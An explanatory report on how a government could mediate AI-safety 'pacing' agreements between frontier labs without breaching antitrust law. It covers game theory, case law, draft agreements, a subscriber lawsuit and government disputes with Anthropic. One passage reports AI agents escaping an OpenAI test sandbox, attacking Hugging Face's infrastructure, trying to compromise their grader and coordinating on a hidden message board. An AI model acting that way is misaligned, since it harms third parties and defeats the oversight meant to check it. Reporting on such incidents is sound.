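# How a government can mediate AI safety agreements between companies without joining them

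## What the companies are asking a government to do

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete closely, and several of their leaders say the competition leaves too little time for safety work. Some of the remedies they propose would require rivals to agree on how fast they build. US antitrust (competition) law forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between competitors to slow down may well be such an agreement. The companies also have little reason to trust each other's promises. Government mediation, in which a public body helps the companies reach an agreement without joining it, is one proposed way around both problems.

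The current request dates from 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He used "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside assessors, called "embedded evaluators", continuing, employee-like access to its work. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance can be verified.

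Mediation is part of the second step. Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government were to mediate "or at least enable" discussions between the labs. He added that the government would not have to participate, but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* in the Los Angeles Times. An antitrust waiver is a statutory exemption from antitrust liability for defined conduct. The law firm Holland & Knight points to a footnote in which Amodei again mentioned both, as "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

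The second step seems to need more than a waiver for conversations. Holland & Knight's lawyers expect this coordination to include checkpoints, under which a model that shows a certain dangerous ability must pass specified safety tests before its developer goes further. It might also include limits on the computing power used in training, or on the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. Because these agreements govern conduct, a waiver that covered only conversations would leave the companies exposed as soon as they acted on what they had agreed.

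### How the request arose and what followed

The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, had already called for a slowdown at the end of an essay on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its own more capable successors. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and forms of governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". The petition did not yet single out the legal position of companies that want to talk to each other.

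An accident in the same month gave the petition more force. According to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the agents tried to compromise the system grading them. OpenAI paused part of its training and slowed other development. Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could, within six to twelve months, take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

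Within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed Amodei's essay, though President Trump soon called fear of AI a "hoax". The companies differed on the waiver. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation. A few days later its policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks, so the talks began before the essay. Lehane thought these talks needed no waiver either. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes them as apparently about cooperating on safety, not about a broader agreement to slow down.

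So the two companies may disagree less than they appear to. Amodei had written that "some forms of coordination" were legally challenging, and Lehane was speaking of other forms. Some antitrust lawyers lean towards OpenAI's view of the milder talks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law gives the companies more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. The request also seems to have grown. By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Anyone asked to mediate should find out which request the companies are making, because a narrow waiver for conversations and a broad exemption for a slowdown require quite different work.

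Amodei's emphasis had changed by 30 November, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In September his second step was for companies to coordinate, with government support where the law stood in the way. In November he described that step as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI, and he outlined legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. Under the pacing principle, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* explains, regulators could block the training or release of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. This is a request for regulation, which would make some private agreements unnecessary. Until Congress passes such a law, the companies can only make agreements among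 themselves or act alone.

### Three roles, and three things that are not mediation

"Mediate" can mean to convene, enable or oversee. Convening means bringing rival companies together and setting the agenda and rules of the meeting, without bargaining or signing. Enabling means removing or reducing the legal risk of talks or agreements between companies, through guidance, clearance or statute. Overseeing means watching the talks or checking the resulting agreement, with the power to object or to withdraw protection. A mediator is the public body or appointed person who does one or more of these things and is not a party to the agreement.

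Different bodies can fill these roles. An antitrust agency can enable a meeting without attending it, and an official with no power over antitrust law can convene one. Amodei's phrase "or at least enable" shows that he would prefer a convener but would accept legal protection alone. The request, as the Associated Press reported it, does not include government oversight, but critics have given a reason for it. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules for the technology. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports his remark alongside that of Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who said in a personal capacity that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an exemption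 together. Oversight by a government that can withdraw the protection would partly address this complaint, but legal protection alone would not.

Signing an agreement is different from mediating one. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six AI companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, though Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not name a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. A government that has signed an agreement has a stake in calling it a success, which makes it a less convincing judge of whether the companies are complying. A president's signature also does not exempt the companies'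 meetings from antitrust law.

A regulator, unlike a mediator, can bind companies that would rather not cooperate. Amodei ranks regulation above voluntary agreement for this reason, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes the September essay, where he calls it the "most effective method of pacing". The heads of the three leading companies have each proposed an existing body as a template. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wants an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers something like FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision, and Altman prefers an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. A mediator has none of these powers, so if an important company stays away, the mediator can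 do little more than report that.

The government also deals with AI companies one at a time. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, it set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but kept the text confidential. In its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the advocacy group ARI asked the president to publish it. Such arrangements may well improve safety inside each company, but a company doesn't learn from them what its rival has promised, which it needs to know when deciding whether to slow down.

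### Why neither company slows alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both refuse than if they both cooperate. The table below gives an invented example with two companies. Each number combines a company's profits and its share of the danger, and higher numbers are better for that company.

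| | Company B paces | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A paces | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| Company A races | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B paces, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by pacing. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and nothing by pacing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 3, although each would get 6 if both paced. Promising each other to pace doesn't change these payoffs, so each still has a reason to break the promise.

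Suppose instead that each company fears an accident enough to value racing ahead of a pacing rival at only 5. Each then does best by pacing if its rival paces and racing if its rival races, so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. If A thinks that B will pace with probability *p*, A can expect 6*p* from pacing and 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) from racing, and pacing is better only when *p* is above three quarters. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The New Indian Express reports on a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that describes a similar case, in which both sides would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will take advantage.

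A mediator can do a good deal in the second game, where one obstacle is that the companies can misjudge each other. Both may hold the value 5 while each believes its rival holds 8, and then both race although neither wants to. A mediator who hears from each company in confidence can correct the mistake, but only within limits, because a company that holds 8 has every reason to say 5. Companies can also volunteer evidence. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that in late November OpenAI published figures on how its models' pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had improved over time, called on others to do the same, and proposed the figures as a measure for pacing.

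The value of *p* represents trust. Regular meetings, a written text and small promises kept in public can raise *p* from a half, where both companies race, to above three quarters, where both pace.

Legal risk makes the agreement worth less to each company. If each expects to lose half a point to lawsuits when both carry out the agreement, joint pacing is worth 5.5, and the confidence that each needs in the other rises from 75% to about 86%. If the expected loss is a full point, no degree of confidence is enough. A government that enables the agreement removes this expected loss, which is why the companies' request for legal cover makes sense even if nobody ever sues them successfully.

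The 8 in the first table is what a company gains by racing in secret while its rival keeps the bargain. A chairman, agenda or waiver does not reduce that gain, and only the prospect of discovery does. Suppose the rival finds out with probability *d*, early enough to start racing again and leave the cheat with 3. Cheating then yields 8 − 5*d* on average, so honest pacing is better only if *d* is above 40%. Reaching that figure may be hard because, as The New Indian Express points out, a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators to address this problem.

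It is uncertain which of the two games the companies are in, and their conduct gives some evidence for each. Axios reports that the July signatories acknowledged that no lab could realistically slow down by itself. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that in September Anthropic had committed only to letting others inspect it, and had made any real slowdown conditional on its rivals. By the end of November the company had gone somewhat further. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and begun a trial rule that a new model must wait 14 days before it helps to research the capabilities of the next. A company can evidently manage a short delay on its own, but a six-week delay is little evidence of whether it could manage a year.

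### What antitrust law forbids and who can enforce it

The legal risk in the example comes mainly from section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court has long read this to cover only unreasonable restraints. The section also requires an agreement, so a company that slows its own work for its own reasons does not violate it. Anthropic's six-week delay therefore raises no difficulty, but the same delay under an understanding with OpenAI might. Courts can infer an unwritten understanding from what companies say and do, and four subscribers who sued in September based their complaint on the companies' public statements.

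Judges have two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable. Some kinds of agreement are per se illegal, which means a court condemns them without examining their effects or the reasons for them. Price fixing is the standard example. For most other agreements, courts apply the rule of reason and weigh the benefits to competition against the harms. A pacing agreement resembles an output restriction, in which competitors agree to produce less, later or worse than they would if they competed. An output restriction with no other purpose is per se illegal. Holland & Knight's lawyers doubt that any safety argument would save an agreement that a court had classed this way. They expect a court to treat companies quite differently if they invest jointly in safety research and set their timetables independently.

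Even the rule of reason gives safety limited weight. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument because courts applying the rule examine how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good. To defend a pacing agreement in court, companies would need to show that it helps competition in some way, for instance by leading to products that customers can trust.

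Four kinds of plaintiff can bring a case. The Justice Department can sue to stop an agreement and can prosecute companies and individuals, though it generally prosecutes agreements between competitors only when they are per se offences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against the same conduct under its own statute and order companies to end it. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents, and most states have their own antitrust laws. Private plaintiffs can sue if the violation has injured their business or property, and if they win, the court must award them three times their loss. In a class action for ten million subscribers who each lost $20, the damages would be $600 million, and each company in the agreement would be liable for all of it.

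A friendly government can offer companies only limited protection because many other parties could sue them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support its price argued that federal officials had known of the scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge, or even tacit approval, conferred no immunity, because Congress had specified how companies were to obtain it. An official who convenes AI companies today likewise gives them no immunity by attending. A promise by the Justice Department not to sue offers more protection, but it does not prevent a state attorney general or a subscriber from suing.

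## Sorting the proposed talks by legal risk

Some of the talks the companies want are already lawful, and a mediator who seeks clearance for them will waste months. Others could expose every participating company to treble damages. The best guide to the risk is whether the companies only share knowledge or also promise each other to build or sell less.

Suppose four labs, called North, South, East and West, bring a government five draft agreements. The table gives the test a US court would probably apply to each. These are predictions, because the courts have little experience with AI safety agreements.

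| Draft agreement | What the labs exchange or restrain | Probable test | Need for a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Threat and incident data | Warnings about attacks, escapes and faults | Rule of reason, low risk | None |
| B. Joint safety testing | Access to models, test methods and results | Rule of reason, low risk for released models and higher for unreleased ones | Guidance helps with unreleased models |
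| C. Common safety standard | A written standard that each lab may adopt or ignore | Rule of reason, low risk while adoption is voluntary | A neutral convener helps |
| D. Capability checkpoints | The release date of a model that fails a test | Uncertain, depending on the design | Legal clearance before signing |
| E. Cap on training compute, or a pause | Development itself | Per se rule | Protection that rests on a statute |

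### Agreements A to C: warnings, tests and standards

Under agreement A, each lab promises to warn the others when somebody attacks its systems or when its own AI agents escape from a test. South is as free to release a model after reading North's warning as it was before. Courts usually judge information exchanges between competitors under the rule of reason, and a warning of this kind has a clear benefit and does almost no harm to competition. The large labs already do some of this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, though few details are public.

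The risk in agreement A is that companies will share competitively sensitive information along with the warnings. According to Holland & Knight, the agents that escaped at OpenAI in July exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and OpenAI afterwards paused work on its next model, Astra. A rival needs to know about the message board so it can look for one in its own tests, but it does not need to know about the delay to Astra, which would help it time its own release.

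Two recent appeals about hotel prices suggest that legal risk depends heavily on the kind of data involved. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a July ruling in which the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a claim that casino-hotels in Atlantic City had fixed room rates through shared software. The hotels had allegedly given the software current, nonpublic prices and occupancy figures, knowing that their competitors did the same. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. According to the law firm Steptoe, the software in that case relied largely on public data, and the hotels were free to ignore its recommendations. Labs that keep commercial facts out of their warnings to each other, and stay free to ignore the warnings they receive, are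 much closer to the Las Vegas hotels.

Agreement B has a precedent from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead sees the restriction to public models as a possible shortcoming, but it kept the legal risk low, since a company learns little about its rival's plans from a model anyone can use. If North hands over an unreleased model, South learns how good North's next product is and roughly when to expect it. A court would probably still apply the rule of reason, as it does to most joint research, but the labs would have to show they had limited who saw the results. An outside tester who gave each lab only its own scores would remove most of this problem.

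Agreement C might recommend that a lab test each new model for its usefulness in making biological weapons and publish the result before release. Common standards narrow the choice of products a little but make them easier to compare, and courts generally weigh the two effects under the rule of reason. A federal statute confirms that this rule applies to standards organisations, but it does not extend this assurance to the companies that take part.

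Agreement C would be riskier if the labs promised each other to follow the standard and punished any that did not, because they would then be restraining one another's products, as in agreement D. It would also be riskier if North, South and East wrote a test that West could not afford, because West could complain that its rivals had used safety to push it out of the market. A public body that invites West and publishes the drafts makes this complaint much harder to sustain, so a convener is useful here even though the labs need no legal protection.

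### Why safety failed as a justification in 1978

Agreements D and E restrain what the labs do, and the labs would naturally argue that this protects the public. The main obstacle to that defence is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a customer until the customer had chosen an engineer. The Court rejected the society's argument that competitive bidding endangers the public.

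The trial court banned the rule without deciding whether the danger was real, and the Supreme Court agreed that it did not need to decide. This is probably the worst part of the case for AI companies, because a judge who followed it could rule against them without weighing the test results and the record of the July escape that they would want to present. The society's defence assumed that competition was itself unreasonable, which the Court called a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. The Court also refused to make an exception for large projects that affect public safety.

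The Court did not rule out narrower rules. The society's ban was absolute, applying to both simple and complicated projects and to both inexperienced and sophisticated customers. The Court accepted that ethical norms can regulate and promote competition, and that such norms fall within the rule of reason. It said the society could ask the trial court to allow a guideline aimed only at deceptively low bids. A promise among labs not to mislead customers about safety results would be a good example of this kind of narrow rule. A checkpoint that gives customers a reliable measure of safety might also qualify, but a general pause looks much more like the engineers' ban.

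The injunction also prohibited the society from issuing any official opinion or guideline stating or implying that competitive bidding was unethical, and the Supreme Court held that this did not violate the First Amendment. A court that struck down a pacing agreement might therefore also prohibit the labs from jointly declaring that faster development is irresponsible.

### The carmakers' joint research

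Federal officials had urged the American carmakers to develop antipollution devices together, but this did not protect them legally. In 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used this cooperation to hold the devices back. Time magazine described the main example, a connection that fed unburned petrol from the crankcase back into the engine and cost the customer $5 to $10. The companies fitted it to all cars from the 1963 models onwards, but the department alleged that they could have done so a year earlier and had agreed to wait. The companies denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler warned that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work the government said it wanted.

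No court decided whether the allegations were true. A grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone, and after eight months of negotiation the companies accepted a court order without admitting liability. Several states, counties and cities tried to join the case to claim treble damages. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), they hoped to block the settlement or force an admission they could use in their own suits. The judge refused to let them join but signed an order allowing claimants to seek the grand jury's evidence by subpoena.

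Private suits followed from all over the country, and a judicial panel combined them in April 1970, according to *In re Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Equip* (1970), a summary in the *Environmental Law Reporter*. These plaintiffs also had difficulties, and in a 1973 ruling, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the court noted their concession that the lawsuit did not concern proof of any specific delay.

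The order against the carmakers is useful to anyone drafting an agreement between labs. ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981) summarises the original order, which barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls or presenting a united front to regulators. The same court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) was milder. It prohibited agreements "to delay installation of Devices" or to restrain each company's own decisions about dates, but it permitted otherwise lawful joint research. It also exempted any agreement that the companies submitted to the Justice Department in writing, if the department consented in writing. Under similar terms, the four labs could sign agreement B at once but would need the government's written consent for D or E. The 1982 judgment bound only the carmakers and expired after five years.

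A judge might well have more sympathy for AI labs than for the carmakers, who allegedly delayed a safety device, because the labs would be delaying the dangerous product to give safety work time to catch up. But the department's complaint was that competitors had agreed on a date, and labs would also be doing that under a pacing agreement.

### Agreements D and E: checkpoints and pauses

Felstead bases his analysis of a pause on a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who set it out in their 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing*. It has five steps:

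1. An evaluator tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

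The legal risk depends on what binds the developers to the third step. Felstead sees little risk if each developer decides for itself, even under heavy public pressure, because there is no agreement. If the developers sign a contract with each other, he sees a considerable risk that a court will condemn it per se as an output restriction. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same outside auditor, whose findings trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, particularly if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion. However, North's failed test would still stop South's work, as it would under a joint restriction on output. If a law requires the pause, obeying it is not a violation.

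In his later article, Felstead points out that a pause works only if the developers commit themselves, notify each other, verify compliance and penalise anyone who defects, and that these same features prove an agreement exists. Careful drafting cannot solve this problem, because developers who leave the features out to reduce their legal risk will have a pause that none of them can trust.

OpenAI's charter shows how a unilateral promise can turn into an agreement. The company promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that rival and start assisting it. Felstead points out that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. Once the two companies had worked out the details, they might have made an agreement to restrict output.

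The legal risk of agreement D depends heavily on its design. Suppose North, South, East and West each promise to hold back any of their own models that can break into computer systems unaided until an auditor has approved its safeguards. If the auditor rejects North's safeguards, the other three go on competing and may even take North's customers. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to this arrangement, perhaps in the shortened form called "quick look", which judges use when the harm to competition is obvious to anyone with a basic grasp of economics. If North's failure also stopped the other three, customers could not switch to any of them, and the risk of per se condemnation would be much higher.

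Under agreement E, the labs promise either to cap the computing power used in any training run or to stop training for six months. They could argue that a cap restricts only an input, since better algorithms might still produce better models. A court is unlikely to accept this, because the purpose of the cap is to make the models improve more slowly. It would probably treat both forms of the agreement as output restrictions and hold them illegal per se.

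### The best argument that a pause is lawful

A lawyer defending a pause would argue that customers cannot distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one, so a disaster at one lab would drive them away from all of them. She would add that a shared checkpoint lets every lab sell a product that people will trust, which a court can count as a benefit to competition. She would have to avoid arguing that competition is dangerous, because the engineers lost with that argument.

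She would also have to persuade the court not to apply the per se rule. Felstead finds two grounds for this in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about college football broadcasts. Courts may decline to apply the rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when the product could not exist unless competitors agreed on some restraints, as football teams must agree on the size of the field. Felstead also quotes Judge Frank Easterbrook's view that the rule of reason is the norm where firms become more productive by combining their efforts. The lawyer would therefore want to make the pause part of a joint project. When the auditor found a dangerous capability, the labs would pool researchers to find its cause and hold back similar models until they found it or sixty days passed.

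Each part of this defence has a weakness. Football cannot exist without agreed rules, but the labs already sell their models without an agreement to pause. Even in a new industry, a judge may find a promise to delay a product familiar. The labs could also do the joint research while South went on selling its model, so they would have to explain why South's release would spoil the work. And they could still lose under the rule of reason, as the NCAA did after avoiding the per se rule.

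Felstead also considers whether frontier AI is different in kind. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product, so a court might be more willing to accept monitored pauses triggered by a failed test. The economics are sound, because buyers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers and competition will supply too little of it. But a bridge collapse also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Supreme Court made no exception for bridges. AI differs in the possible scale of the harm, but a trial judge would have to be bold to base an exception on that alone.

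The argument is therefore respectable for a short delay under an independent auditor after a failed test, but weak for an open-ended cap. Even a good argument may not satisfy a company's general counsel, who, as Felstead points out, must decide whether the company wants to spend years in litigation to find out if the argument is right.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. Each pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

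The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow their development, and that they did so largely on 12 September, when the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* adds that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to a July statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement appears to be the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which employees signed.

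The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for models that keep improving, and get less for their money if the models improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They accept that development may need to slow for safety, but object to the method, which they call a "shortcut". According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. They concede little by this, because US law generally protects competitors who petition the government together.

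The hardest question for the plaintiffs is whether public endorsements amount to an agreement. They can point to an invitation and three favourable replies on the same day, and an agreement made in public is as illegal as a secret one. They can also quote Altman, who wrote that the companies need not wait for an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". But it is unclear what the companies would have agreed to. Amodei proposed several kinds of limit without specifying a common cap or length of delay, and he wrote that some of the coordination would need government support. Praising a proposal to negotiate also falls short of promising to slow down. In the Las Vegas case, the Ninth Circuit also required a causal link between the agreement and the restraint, so the plaintiffs will have to show that some company slowed down because of what the others had said.

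The private talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which began before the essay, may provide better evidence. If the case goes forward, the plaintiffs can demand notes and messages from those meetings. They will probably also ask why Anthropic delayed its next model this autumn, and Anthropic will want documents from that time showing that it decided alone.

The plaintiffs must also prove that they lost something. Legal 500 reports that Judge Rita Lin recently dismissed claims by consumers who said that Google's agreements to be the default search engine had stifled innovation. They had no evidence that better search would have been available without those agreements. The AI subscribers would similarly have to show which improvements the companies withheld and when subscribers would otherwise have had them. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*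 reports that another California judge dismissed the antitrust claim in a class action by ChatGPT users against Microsoft, though that dispute concerned OpenAI's use of Microsoft's cloud computing.

In a hypothetical case, ten million subscribers pay $20 a month for six months, or $1.2 billion in all. If the agreement made the service worth 5% less to them, they lost $60 million, which the court would triple to $180 million. Nobody can observe that percentage, so an economist would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement. A 1% loss would make the award $36 million, and a 20% loss would make it $720 million. Companies of this size could pay $180 million without much trouble, so the years of litigation and the exposure of internal records may deter them more than the award.

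The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, which usually requires customers to bring their claims one at a time and so makes small claims hardly worth pursuing. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI leave the joint case. That ruling, the latest reported, did not decide whether the companies had made an agreement at all.

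## Choosing a mediator the companies can trust

A mediator needs to know things that companies hide from each other. To learn whether four labs would accept the same checkpoint, it must hear which of them has failed a safety test and when each expects to release its next model. A lab will share this only with someone who cannot later use it against the lab. The US government has trouble promising that because it buys models from these companies, regulates them, and in 2026 fought one of them in court.

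The plausible candidates are the White House, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the antitrust agencies, a security agency, and an independent chair appointed by the government. They differ in authority, technical skill and ability to keep secrets, but the hardest problem is probably conflict of interest, as two disputes with Anthropic illustrate.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

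In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked for the right to put Claude, the company's AI model, to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk to national security and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might instead treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

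Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's most capable model.

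Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under one statute, which covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other, which covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated its product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive.

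Both courts could be right about their statutes, but they disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment. In his memorandum, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and nobody had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The majority in Washington, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), answered that Anthropic had argued for safety limits for years while the Pentagon kept buying from it. In its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term. This explains the timing well, but it is a weaker explanation for why the government also cut Anthropic off from civilian agencies and from contractors' private business. Those measures were at issue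 only in California.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

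The Washington ruling matters to any mediator. Suppose North, South, East and West agree that their models will refuse to help with a certain kind of cyberattack. Each lab would train the refusal into its model, and the Pentagon could argue that each had "manipulated" a product the Pentagon uses. That worry is reasonable for a customer. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. But a customer with this worry is not neutral about safety limits, so a mediator should get the Pentagon's written position on any shared restriction before the labs sign.

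### The June export controls

The second dispute began with a complaint from another company. About ten days after the 2 June executive order on voluntary model reviews, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, in Anthropic's new Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 voluntarily. Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify such a broad step. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that the company had 90 minutes to take the models down.

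On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Commerce let about 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, after Anthropic made several security commitments. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company failed to keep them.

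The legal basis is disputed. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the government's authority plausible and the facts unclear, while an essay in the Harvard Law Review expressed doubt that giving someone access to a model counts as releasing controlled technology. The official in charge of export controls told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review, which leaves companies few ways to challenge them.

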